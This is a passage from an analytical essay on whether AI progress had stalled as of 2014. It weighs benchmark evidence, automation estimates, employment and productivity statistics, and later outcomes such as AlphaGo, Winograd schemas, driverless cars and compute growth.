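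Overall, Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would make them a third to a half of the total. Most areas had improved fairly smoothly, in small steps. This supports Hanson's picture of steady progress, at least for the kinds of problem Grace could measure.

Grace pointed out that those problems may not be typical, since people tend to write about the algorithms that have improved most. In regular satisfiability contests, programs got 5 to 15% better a year. But one researcher who wanted to illustrate fast progress chose a problem that took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001. Grace thought the production-planning benchmark that Hanson cited was very likely hand-picked too.

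Grace's summary does not separate the contributions of hardware and algorithms to progress in machine learning, the area that mattered most to the dispute. It describes "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" over recent decades, but faster recent progress in some vision tasks. Grace finished the study in December 2013, and AI Impacts later added a note that progress in machine learning appeared to have sped up since then.

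### Describing pictures

Captioning, where Brooks granted that machines had beaten expectations, shows how hard it can be to infer a rate of progress from two results.

*Video In Sentences Out* (Barbu, Bridge and colleagues, 2012) described the video program that had impressed Hanson. The program looked for 25 kinds of object in every frame, linked the detections into paths, and compared the paths with patterns it had learned for 48 verbs. It then filled in a template such as "X approached Y" using a vocabulary of 118 words. A typical result was "The upright person hit the big ball."

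The program wrote three sentences for each of 749 videos, one for each of the three verbs it ranked most likely. Human judges rated 601 of the 2,247 sentences true, which is the 26.7% that Hanson reported. The same output scores 25.5% if we count only the program's first choice for each video, and 49.4%, nearly twice as high, if we count a video as a success whenever at least one of its three sentences was true.

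In November 2014 several groups published captioning systems for photographs within days of each other. The one from Google, which Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, described, had no templates. A convolutional network turned the photograph into a list of numbers. A second network used the list to choose a first word, then chose each later word in the light of the earlier ones, until it produced a signal to stop. Its makers trained it to give a high probability to captions that people had written, where the probability of a caption is the product of the probabilities of its words:

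P(caption) = P(word 1 | picture) × P(word 2 | picture, word 1) × …

Microsoft's system came out at the same time. Platt reported in *Rapid Progress in Automatic Image Captioning* that people judged its captions to be as good as or better than human ones for 23.3% of the photographs.

The 2012 score of 26.7 and Microsoft's score of 23.3 are not comparable, so the lower figure is not evidence that machines had got worse at describing what they saw. The judges in 2012 only decided whether a sentence was true, whereas Microsoft's judges decided whether a caption was at least as good as a person's, and a true caption can easily fail that test. For one photograph, Microsoft's system wrote "A cat sitting on top of a bed". This was correct, but the human caption also mentioned a person behind an open laptop and said that the cat was looking at the screen. The material also differed, since the 2012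 system described actions in videos and Microsoft's described still photographs.

Google's ratings can't be converted into a measure of truth either, though they look closer to one. Raters gave 4 to a caption without errors, 3 to one with minor errors, 2 to one somewhat related to the photograph and 1 to an unrelated one. On the set where Google's program did best, its average was about 2.7. The program could have reached that average with flawless captions for 57% of the photographs and unrelated ones for the rest, or with no flawless captions, if 70% had earned a 3 and 30% a 2.

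Vinyals and colleagues could fairly compare their Google program with an earlier group's system because both had been scored on the same scale and the same photographs, a collection called Flickr8k. Raters gave the earlier system 2.08, Google's 2.37 and human captions 3.89, so Google's program closed 16% of the gap between the earlier system and human captions. In BLEU, counting single words only, the scores were 48, 63 and 70, so it closed 68% of the gap. A reader could have concluded that captioning was nearly solved or had barely begun, depending on which score they looked at.

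The human ratings deserve more trust than the BLEU scores. Microsoft's system beat people on one version of BLEU, by 21.05 to 19.32, and Platt advised readers to take this with "a gigantic boulder of salt". There is also reason to be cautious about Google's program, because 80% of its preferred captions already appeared word for word in its training data. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (2015) tested programs that found similar photographs and copied a caption from one of them. People judged the copied captions as good as or better than a human's 27.6% of the time, compared with 23.3% for Microsoft's November system. A later version of Microsoft's system did clearly better than the copying programs.

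Captioning had nevertheless improved greatly by 2014, though nobody had quantified the improvement. The 2012 program was limited to 24 nouns and hand-written templates, while the programs of 2014 could caption ordinary photographs and learned from examples how to form sentences.

### A trend or a burst

The winning error rate on ImageNet fell by more than half in two years on an unchanged test, which by itself refutes the claim that AI's abilities had stopped improving.

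Whether progress had slowed depends on the task and the scale. Grace points out that progress which slows by one measure always speeds up by some other, as ImageNet illustrates. From 2011 to 2014, the winning error rate fell by 2.4, 9.4, 4.7 and 5.0 percentage points, so the fastest year was 2012. As a share of the remaining errors, the largest drop came in 2014. On either scale, progress was faster after 2011 than before, so image recognition had not slowed. Neither had recognition of telephone speech. Go programs had kept improving at their old pace, while progress had slowed on the language tasks that Davis described. Russell's "accelerating rapidly" was therefore right about perception, and Hanson's steady pace about Go, but these rates cannot sensibly be averaged into a single rate for AI.

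The claim that AI was not moving towards general intelligence had not been refuted, mostly because no one had tested it. One piece of evidence against it was that, within about three years, deep networks had matched or beaten specialised methods in photographs, speech, faces and video games, and had come close in translation. Vinyals and colleagues also found that some of the learning carried over between tasks when they built their captioner on a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Larson had expected narrow successes to stay separate. But although the same method worked on many tasks, each program did only one, which is still far short of a machine that can do many.

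The complaint about broken promises also stood. No error rate from 2014 could rescue a forecast that had already failed in the 1980s.

It was unclear whether the fast gains would last. In an October 2014 conference talk, *AI in 2014*, Cronin (2014) quoted a warning from Yann LeCun. LeCun said that a new set of methods feels like an open highway, but "we are really driving in a thick fog" and there is a brick wall at the far end. His examples included perceptrons, rule-based systems and earlier neural networks. Davis's account of how language tasks level off also suggests that deep learning had made a new set of easy gains and would soon run out of them.

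The ImageNet scores could not rule this out. The switch to deep networks in 2012 could happen only once, so the evidence for a continuing trend consists of the two gains that followed it. If the error had gone on shrinking at the average rate of those two years, it would have reached about 4.3% in 2015. If the method had been about to hit a wall at 5%, the error would have been at least 5%. The two forecasts differ by less than a point for the next year, and three scores are far too few to choose between them. (The error did keep falling, to 2.25% in 2017, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) records.)

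Deep networks produced the gains in speech recognition, image recognition and translation. Gains in all three fields are less likely to be luck than a gain in one, but if deep networks had a limit, all three might have reached it at about the same time.

A better reason to expect more progress was that researchers could say what had produced the gains. The Toronto network needed a million labelled photographs and fast chips, and both were becoming easier to get. Vinyals and colleagues predicted that captioning programs like theirs would improve as the collections of captioned pictures grew. An observer in December 2014 could therefore reasonably have expected several more years of progress on tasks with plentiful examples and answers that were easy to mark right or wrong. The observer could not have used the same reasoning to forecast progress in robots and common sense, where researchers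 had neither the examples nor an agreed test.

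## What employment and productivity figures showed

Benchmarks in 2014 covered only a few tasks, but governments had decades of figures on jobs and output for the whole economy. If machines were quickly gaining useful abilities, companies should have needed fewer people for the same work. Optimists cited forecasts of how many jobs would soon be automated, and doubters cited steady employment and weak growth.

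### Seventy labels and 47%

The most famous number in this debate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated how many American jobs computers could do. This was close to Nilsson's employment test, except that they judged occupations from written descriptions.

Frey and Osborne took their job descriptions from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. Their 702 occupations covered 97% of American employment. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise.

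To extend these labels to the other 632, they picked three things they thought would be hard for machines: handling objects in cluttered or awkward places, creativity, and dealing with people. O*NET rates every occupation on nine related features, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is in the middle and open-heart surgery is high.

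A statistical classifier then learned from the 70 examples which ratings went with which label. It gave each occupation a score *f*, which could be positive or negative, and converted the score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. The classifier could weight a feature differently depending on the others, for example by counting it only when another was high.

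Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, using 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler model with fixed weights.

The check shows that the researchers labelled occupations consistently, but not that their labels were right. If they had overestimated what computers could do with paperwork, the classifier would have learned the same mistake and still passed. The check also covered only occupations that the researchers had found easy to judge, so the classifier was probably less reliable on the other 632.

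Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of computerisation was above 70%. These occupations employed 47% of American workers. Another 19% worked in occupations with a probability between 30% and 70%, and 33% in occupations below 30%.

The 47% figure is the share of workers in occupations that the classifier scored above a chosen threshold. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". But they also wrote that most transport workers and office staff were likely to be replaced, so readers who carelessly took the number as a forecast weren't entirely to blame. Even an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes it as a "forecast of a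 47-percent decline in the total number of jobs".

The 47% estimate was the best-known warning about fast automation, but few people who quoted it mentioned that Frey and Osborne also expected automation to slow down. They thought the first wave would end in a "technological plateau", because machines would still be poor at the three hard things.

### The same labels and 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks and not occupations, and that people with the same job title often do quite different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, yet only 24% of these clerks worked without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92% chance, and only 4% of them worked without either.

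Arntz and her colleagues reused the Oxford probabilities rather than asking experts to judge the tasks again. They matched the probabilities to American workers in an international survey that had asked people what they did at work. The survey's occupation codes were broad, so each worker could match several of the 702 occupations. A statistical model estimated which match was most plausible and how the probability varied with the worker's tasks, education, income and other characteristics. The model then predicted a new probability for each person.

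With the same 70% threshold, only 9% of American workers were at high risk. The average for 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was also 9%, with national shares ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

The result fell so far because the new probabilities clustered near the middle of the scale, whereas Frey and Osborne had put most workers near one end or the other. A bookkeeper who spends half the day with clients now got a lower probability than one who works alone, and many such workers dropped below 70%.

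Part of the fall may come from the statistics rather than from the tasks. A model of this kind predicts an average for people who give similar answers. Suppose half of them have an Oxford probability of 95% and half have 35%. The model gives them all about 65%, so none count as high risk, although half did under the Oxford probabilities. If the survey missed what distinguishes the two halves, the new figure is too low. Arntz and colleagues were right that Frey and Osborne had ignored differences within occupations, but 9% isn't a firm estimate either.

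A later OECD study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, *Automation, skills use and training*, used more detailed occupation codes and kept closer to the Oxford list of tasks that are hard to automate. It estimated that about 14% of jobs in 32 countries were at high risk of automation, GeekWire reported.

All three estimates are based on the same judgements about 70 occupations, but they extend those judgements to the rest of the workforce in different ways. The disagreement over the 47% and 9% figures was therefore mostly about how employers divide up work, and neither figure was a new measurement of what machines could do.

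### What happened to the jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics article followed 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. Here is how employment changed in some of them. The figures for the first decade leave out the self-employed, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Occupation | 1999–2009 | 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −50.9% |
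| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −41.3% |
| Reporters and news analysts | −19.6% | −28.3% |
| Retail salespeople | +12.9% | +0.5% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | −0.5% | +8.9% |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +32.0% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193.3% | +49.4% |
| The cited occupations together | +8.5% | +7.5% |
| All American jobs | +10.5% | +6.6% |

As a group, the occupations that were supposed to be in danger grew slightly faster than the rest after 2008. The ones that shrank most had already been shrinking before deep learning, and the article found no break in the trend. Employment rose by 13.9% across ten occupations that earlier computers had probably not affected much, such as cleaners, truck drivers and fast-food workers.

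Brooks (2017) criticized a news graphic predicting that the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from 1 million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He pointed out that no robots were doing this work and that nobody had given a realistic demonstration of one that could. The bureau counted about 1.2 million landscaping and groundskeeping workers in both 2008 and 2018.

These figures are good evidence that AI was not about to cause mass unemployment in the 2010s, but they provide little evidence about progress in AI itself, as two of the occupations show.

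Employment of programmers and translators did not track what machines could do. The number of programmers fell by two fifths over a decade, though machines couldn't program. Brooks wrote in the same essay that no software understood a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first course. Something else must have caused most of the fall. The bureau mentions two possible causes that apply to many occupations, work moving abroad and changes in how statisticians classify jobs. Over the same years machine translation improved enormously, and by 2017 Facebook was using neural networks for more than 4.5 billion translations a day, yet employment of interpreters and translators rose by half.

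Cheaper translation may even have helped translators, if it led companies to deal with more foreign customers. Similarly, the bureau says that software lowers the price of financial advice, so some people who could never have afforded a human adviser start to use it. Serving these people with software doesn't put any adviser out of work.

### Looking for a break

Robin Hanson wanted a more systematic test of his view that nothing unusual was happening. He and Keller Scholl collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They reasoned that if a new kind of machine was spreading, the level of automation should rise and different kinds of job should become automated. For instance, a company with only mechanical equipment might automate a packing line, while one with deep learning might automate the inspection of photographs.

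In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), Scholl and Hanson tried to predict each job's level of automation from its pay, its employment, 251 O*NET features, and two published measures of how vulnerable jobs were to future automation. Pay, employment and the two vulnerability measures together explained about 15% of the variation. The best 25 O*NET features explained about 55%, and adding the two vulnerability measures to them explained almost nothing more.

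The strongest predictor of a job's automation was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of the work, as on an old-fashioned assembly line. Most of the other good predictors also made sense for traditional machinery. These predictors worked equally well at the beginning and end of the period. The average reported level of automation did not change noticeably, and jobs that became more automated did not on average lose pay or employment.

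The only clear change was that jobs' features had become more suitable for automation, enough to raise the expected level of automation by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson suggested in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a 2020 blog post, that this happens because employers automate neighbouring tasks. For example, a person's work may become more regular when a machine supplies the parts.

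The study, published in *Economics Letters* in 2020, supports Hanson's picture of slow and steady job displacement, but it could have missed a recent break in that trend. It had only 1,505 reports for 832 jobs over twenty years, an average of fewer than two per job. The job features were also often old. Freeman and Ganguli (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, explain that each yearly release of O*NET updates about 100 occupations and repeats older ratings for the other 800 or so. Updating them all takes about nine years at that rate, so many ratings in the 2019 release would have been from the first years of deep learning.

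In *Automation*, a post about the working paper, Hanson acknowledged another weakness, that experts may have changed their idea of what counts as "highly automated". Someone who rated an office in 1999 might have been impressed by a spreadsheet that a rater in 2019 took for granted. If standards rose, he wrote, automation "may have increased greatly" without any change in the ratings. This problem affects the average level of automation much more than the study's stronger finding, about which jobs were automated.

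In May 2025 Hanson added that, according to Scholl, five more years of data hadn't changed the results much.

### Gordon's objection

Productivity figures seemed to support the doubters more strongly. Labour productivity is the value of what an economy produces divided by the hours people work. If machines do more of the work, productivity should rise, whether or not the workers they replace find other jobs.

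American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2014 that the faster growth had been a one-off and that slow growth was normal. Computers and the internet had changed how offices and shops worked, he argued, and most of the gains from that change had already been made. He didn't say that technical progress would stop, but on his account smarter software was unlikely to boost the economy as much as the first wave of computers had.

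Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, report that the productivity slowdown Gordon described in the United States also occurred in 28 of 29 other OECD countries. Excluding the worst recession years, 2008 and 2009, makes little difference. Some economists suspected that the statistics missed the benefits of free services such as social networks. Several studies found that this explained little of the slowdown, and earlier statistics had missed benefits too.

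Erik Brynjolfsson had co-written two of the optimists' popular books, so he had a reputation to defend. He and his co-authors accepted the figures and disputed what followed from them. They started by asking whether slow growth in one decade predicts slow growth in the next. For the United States since 1948, the line that best fits the data is roughly:

growth in the next decade = 1.95 + 0.086 × growth in the last decade

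After a decade of 2.8% annual growth, the line predicts 2.2% a year for the next decade, and after one of 1.3%, it predicts 2.1%. Growth in one decade explains less than 1% of the variation in the next. This evidence is limited because the 50 data points are overlapping ten-year periods from under seventy years of history, which contain only six or seven separate decades. Still, there was no statistical support for extrapolating from the slowdown.

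Their own explanation was delay. Some inventions, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, are useful almost everywhere, and economists call them general-purpose technologies. Such a technology takes a long time to raise productivity because companies need years to buy enough of it to affect national figures, and they also have to invent other things to go with it. Steam engines first pumped water out of coal mines, and the larger gains came with better factory machinery, railways and steamships, and even standard time, which railways needed for their timetables.

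Productivity can fall at first when companies adopt a new technology. A company that retrains its staff and reorganises its work pays for hours that produce nothing for sale, and statisticians mostly don't count the new know-how as output. Productivity growth therefore looks weak while the company is investing and strong once the investment starts to raise output. This pattern is called the productivity J-curve.

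People could use this argument to excuse any number of bad years. In 2014 Gordon and Brynjolfsson would both have expected slow growth, so slow growth was not evidence for one view over the other. Only a later acceleration could help decide between them, and even then there would need to be some evidence that AI had caused it.

The productivity slowdown began in about 2005, seven years before the Toronto network won the ImageNet contest, so a failure of deep learning can't have caused it. Worldwide investment in private AI companies rose from $589 million in 2012 to more than $5 billion by 2016. Even the later sum was tiny relative to the world economy, so nobody should have expected to see its effects in national accounts.

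Even if machines had learned one of the hardest tasks on the optimists' list, the effect might have been hard to see in the productivity figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues imagined that self-driving vehicles cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million. Private employers outside farming had about 122 million workers, so 120 million could produce the same output, a productivity gain of 1.7%. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.17 percentage points to annual growth, which is smaller than many of the ordinary ups and downs in the figures.

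Some commentators nevertheless drew conclusions about the technology from economic figures. An article republished by UNU-MERIT (2019), a research institute in the Netherlands, noted that American unemployment was at a historic low six years after the 47% estimate. British productivity had meanwhile grown more slowly than in any decade since 1761. The article gave sensible reasons why AI had had little effect, such as most firms' difficulty in collecting enough data. But it also said that current AI was good at finding patterns in large datasets "and not much else". Employment figures cannot support that claim, because a firm without data gets no benefit from a program, however capable the program is.

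### After the language models

The gap between AI's abilities and its effect on productivity became easier to see once programs could write. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) still lists time lags and bottlenecks among the factors that determine how much AI raises productivity. The NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* says gains had appeared in laboratory studies and businesses but might take longer to appear in national statistics.

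Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, explains the part that bottlenecks play. AI agents had begun to do programming work that people had done by hand only weeks before, but the tasks around it hadn't sped up, and some might even take longer until companies reorganised. The arithmetic is simple. If a task takes up a share *s* of the working day and a machine makes it *k* times faster, total output rises by a factor of:

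1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

If a programmer spends 30% of the day writing code and the rest in meetings, testing and working out what the customer wants, a tool that makes the writing 10 times faster would raise the programmer's output by 37%. A tool that makes it 100 times faster would raise output by 42%. An economist who measured only finished software would barely notice the difference between the two tools.

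Hiring may react to AI sooner than productivity does. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how much of the work language models could do. In the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall.

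OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but interest rates were also rising then, and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. The economists allowed for this by comparing workers within the same firm, so a company that cut all its hiring would not produce the result, though one that cut junior programmers first for financial reasons still could. The finding is suggestive. It also shows how a real effect can be hard to see in the totals, because people in their early twenties make up a small part of most occupations. Scholl's extra five years of data rate whole occupations, so such an effect could easily be absent from them.

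### Reading the labour market of 2014

The delay between a new AI ability and its effect on jobs varies. Six years after the ImageNet result of 2012, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no break in employment trends in the occupations people worried about. If the payroll study is right, language models affected the hiring of young workers within three years. Offices adopt browser-based software much faster than building sites adopt robots, and employers can stop recruiting long before they are ready to dismiss anyone.

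Advances in AI can also either raise or lower employment, as the examples of programmers and translators show, so large job losses in 2014 would have been weak evidence that AI was advancing.

The lack of a wave of automation by 2014 was very weak evidence that AI progress had stalled. Hardly any companies were using the new methods yet, so there would probably have been no wave even if AI had been progressing rapidly for two years. If, for illustration, the probability of seeing no wave was 98% under a stall and 95% under rapid progress, someone who had thought the two equally likely should have raised their estimate of a stall from 50% to 50.8%.

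## How the claims of 2014 turned out

Job and productivity figures were a poor guide to what machines could do, but people had also made direct claims about machines' abilities. By late 2026 anyone could check those claims against what had happened.

Rémi Coulom, the programmer behind Crazy Stone, guessed in *Wired* in May 2014 that machines might need ten more years to master Go. That November a commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that image recognition was nearing the end of its easy gains. At the end of 2015 Edge published an essay predicting that the AI "bubble" of the previous two years would fade and describing driverless cars as needing a lot more work.

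A forecast can fail even though it was a sensible reading of the evidence, so the table judges truth and reasonableness separately.

| Claim | What had happened by late 2026 | True? | Reasonable at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson (2012): at the current pace, human-level machines are at least a century away | Progress sped up | The date is still open, but the pace did not hold | Yes about the past, less so as a forecast |
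| Levesque and colleagues (2012): passing the Winograd test would take knowledge of the world | Language models passed 90% in 2019 | Disputed | Yes, though some colleagues had doubts |
| Coulom (May 2014): Go might take ten more years | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | No | Yes for small projects |
| Aaron Dollar (May 2014): robotic grasping has come under 1% of the way in 20 years | Robots still lagged well behind software | Broadly | Yes |
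| Reading-group member (September 2014): AI is taking over neither mathematics nor programming | AI had helped prove famous theorems and wrote most of the leading laboratories' code | True then, out of date now | Yes |
| LessWrong commenter (November 2014): the easy gains in image recognition are nearly over | The ImageNet error fell by another two thirds by 2017 | No | Yes |
| Edge (end of 2015): the bubble will fade and progress will be slow and steady | Progress sped up and investment soared | No | Partly |
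| Edge (end of 2015): driverless cars need a lot more work | Waymo served the public in 14 cities | Yes | Yes |

This list is too short and too hand-picked to show whether sceptics were right more often than optimists.

### Coulom's ten years

A common guess was that machines would need another ten years to master Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, the best Go programs had been stuck around the level of strong amateurs for years. They chose a move by playing out many partly random games from the current position and seeing which move won most often. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) suggested that this use of randomness might let machines master the game.

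Random games alone weren't enough, and the missing part came from image recognition. That December, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) used the kind of network that had won the ImageNet contest to predict experts' moves. It also pointed out that nobody had found good rules for judging which player was ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one network to suggest plausible moves, another to judge who was ahead, and a search to look further into the game. Hassabis (2026) explains in *From games to biology and beyond* that it learned from games between people and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015. In March 2016, 22 months after Coulom's guess, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

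Other people made better forecasts than Coulom, though he knew computer Go as well as anyone. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' performance and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. In 2015 Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most. Progress had slowed after Yamashita's forecast, though, so someone who extended the trend again in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date.

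AlphaGo also had a larger staff and far more hardware than earlier Go programs. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, and the largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although Facebook's had up to 64 graphics chips. On the smallest hardware DeepMind tested, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and adding hardware was enough to raise it from amateur to professional strength.

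Coulom's guess was therefore reasonable for the small projects that had built Go programs until then. But it didn't account for a rich company taking up the problem, a possibility that game researchers were discussing within about a year.

### Easy gains in image recognition

The LessWrong commenter was right that machines were quickly approaching human level on simple pictures. Within three months, one had passed the better of ImageNet's two human labellers. But the easy gains weren't over, as the winning error rate fell by another two thirds in the next three years.

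The commenter had only three years of results from deep networks and could not have known this. The speed was also unusual. AI Impacts found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at labelling ImageNet photographs. They took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft.

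### How language models solved the schemas

For several years the Winograd schemas looked as hard as Levesque had hoped. At the first contest, in 2016, no program did much better than chance. The first program to beat chance on the original collection scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

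The successful programs were language models, networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Such a model can answer the trophy question by replacing "it" with each noun and comparing the probabilities of the two sentences. Researchers then trained the models further on similar questions, including a collection of about 44,000 written by online workers.

Kocijan, the sceptic Gary Marcus, and Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the challenge, concluded that passing it did not demonstrate common sense. The fact that a small object fits into a larger one is useful for understanding a story, packing a box or programming a robot, but a model trained to resolve pronouns might be able to use it only to resolve pronouns.

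That objection is strong against the models of 2019, which had been trained on this kind of question. It is weaker against later models, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that the study they cited for it didn't cover models without such training. They also suggested harder tests, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or following spoken or written instructions for a new task. By late 2026, general-purpose models routinely did both. They still make mistakes, but it is no longer plausible that they can apply everyday knowledge only to working out what pronouns refer to.

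Levesque's idea was reasonable, but several colleagues saw its weakness early. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. That April Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably crack the challenge, and a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, later built the first system that did much better than chance.

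### Mathematics and programming

In September 2014, a member of the *Superintelligence Reading Group* wrote that AI was not taking over mathematical research or programming "so far". This was true, and the member reasonably took it as a sign that the "thinking" parts of research were hard to automate.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. Prime numbers, those divisible only by one and themselves, become rarer as numbers grow, but the gaps between them look irregular. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far that estimate can be from the true count.

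Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result was stronger than the one OpenAI had released that September.

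The Riemann proof is a feat of programming as well, since it is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

One reply in the 2014 discussion has held up well. JonathanGossage, another member, thought that writing and debugging code was the easier part of a programmer's job and would not need human-level intelligence. He wrote that deciding what a program should do would need at least human-like ability for most non-trivial problems. Machines later took over much of the coding, while people still chose many of the goals, as Alpöge did when he set out to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

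### Cars and robots

The sceptics' claims about machines that move held up better. By the end of 2015 carmakers were announcing that self-driving cars would soon be on the roads. The Edge essay called this enthusiasm naive, arguing that people adopt heavy machines that move among them much more slowly than new web software. Human drivers killed more than 3,000 people a day worldwide, but the essay predicted that a few deaths caused by self-driving cars would provoke far more caution. Test cars were already having many minor accidents. Their makers blamed the other drivers, but self-driving cars would have to share the road with those drivers.

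Driverless cars took more than a decade to become an ordinary service, even in a limited number of places. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a fully autonomous ride. In California alone, Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day.

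Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Those miles greatly affect whether the service makes money, but they are not evidence against the cars' ability to drive.

Google's early cars relied on a safety driver to deal with emergencies, but the cars now deal with them on their own. This greatly weakens Levy and Murnane's 2004 claim about driving on the open road, though the claim keeps some force because the service still covers only selected cities.

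Robots that handle objects remained further behind, much as Dollar's low estimate for robotic grasping implied. In late 2026 companies were still mostly demonstrating or trying out general-purpose robots, while software agents were already doing long programming tasks at work. A likely reason is that the web holds an enormous amount of text to learn from, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel and do. Physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, are also harder to undo than mistakes in code.

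Building machines that "think" has mostly remained easier than building machines that move about, and people who predicted in 2014 that robots would improve slowly were largely right.

### The bubble and the century

The Edge essay was much less accurate about AI in general. It said there was no scientific reason to expect "a sudden and sustained series" of breakthroughs, and it predicted slow and steady gains. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about three months later. The bubble didn't fade either, and AI became more capable as investment grew. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) calls the AI boom the most expensive in history and Anthropic's IPO the biggest ever.

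The essay's reasoning was sensible, since enthusiasts had wrongly predicted a run of breakthroughs in the 1950s, the 1960s and the 1980s. But three earlier waves of optimism are a small sample, and by 2015 the ImageNet scores were better evidence, showing progress that was neither slow nor steady.

Hanson's forecast is harder to judge because he said human-level machines were at least a century away only if the pace held. As a rough check, a field that covers 5 to 10% of the distance in 20 years, his own figure, would cover another 3.5 to 7% in the following 14. That would put the typical field 8.5 to 17% of the way in 2026, which may be about right, or even too high, for robotic grasping but is far too low for programming or working with language.

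### What observers had missed

The computing power behind AI had begun to grow much faster. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone programs from seven decades and estimated how many calculations their makers had used to train each one. Until about 2010 the number doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. After that it doubled about every 6 months. The growth over any period is:

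growth = 2^(months in the period / months per doubling)

Training computation doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2014, growing about 340-fold. At the earlier doubling time of 21.3 months, it would have grown about fivefold.

Faster chips can't explain a change that large, because chips had been improving all along. People were also buying many more of them. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue did against the chess champion two decades earlier. Processors had become about 100 times better, but AlphaGo also used 75 times as many, which a forecast based only on better chips would have missed.

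Sevilla and colleagues also found that in late 2015 large companies began training programs with 10 to 100 times as much computation as other programs, starting with AlphaGo. Computation for these programs then doubled about every 10 months, though the researchers were not confident that the programs formed a separate group.

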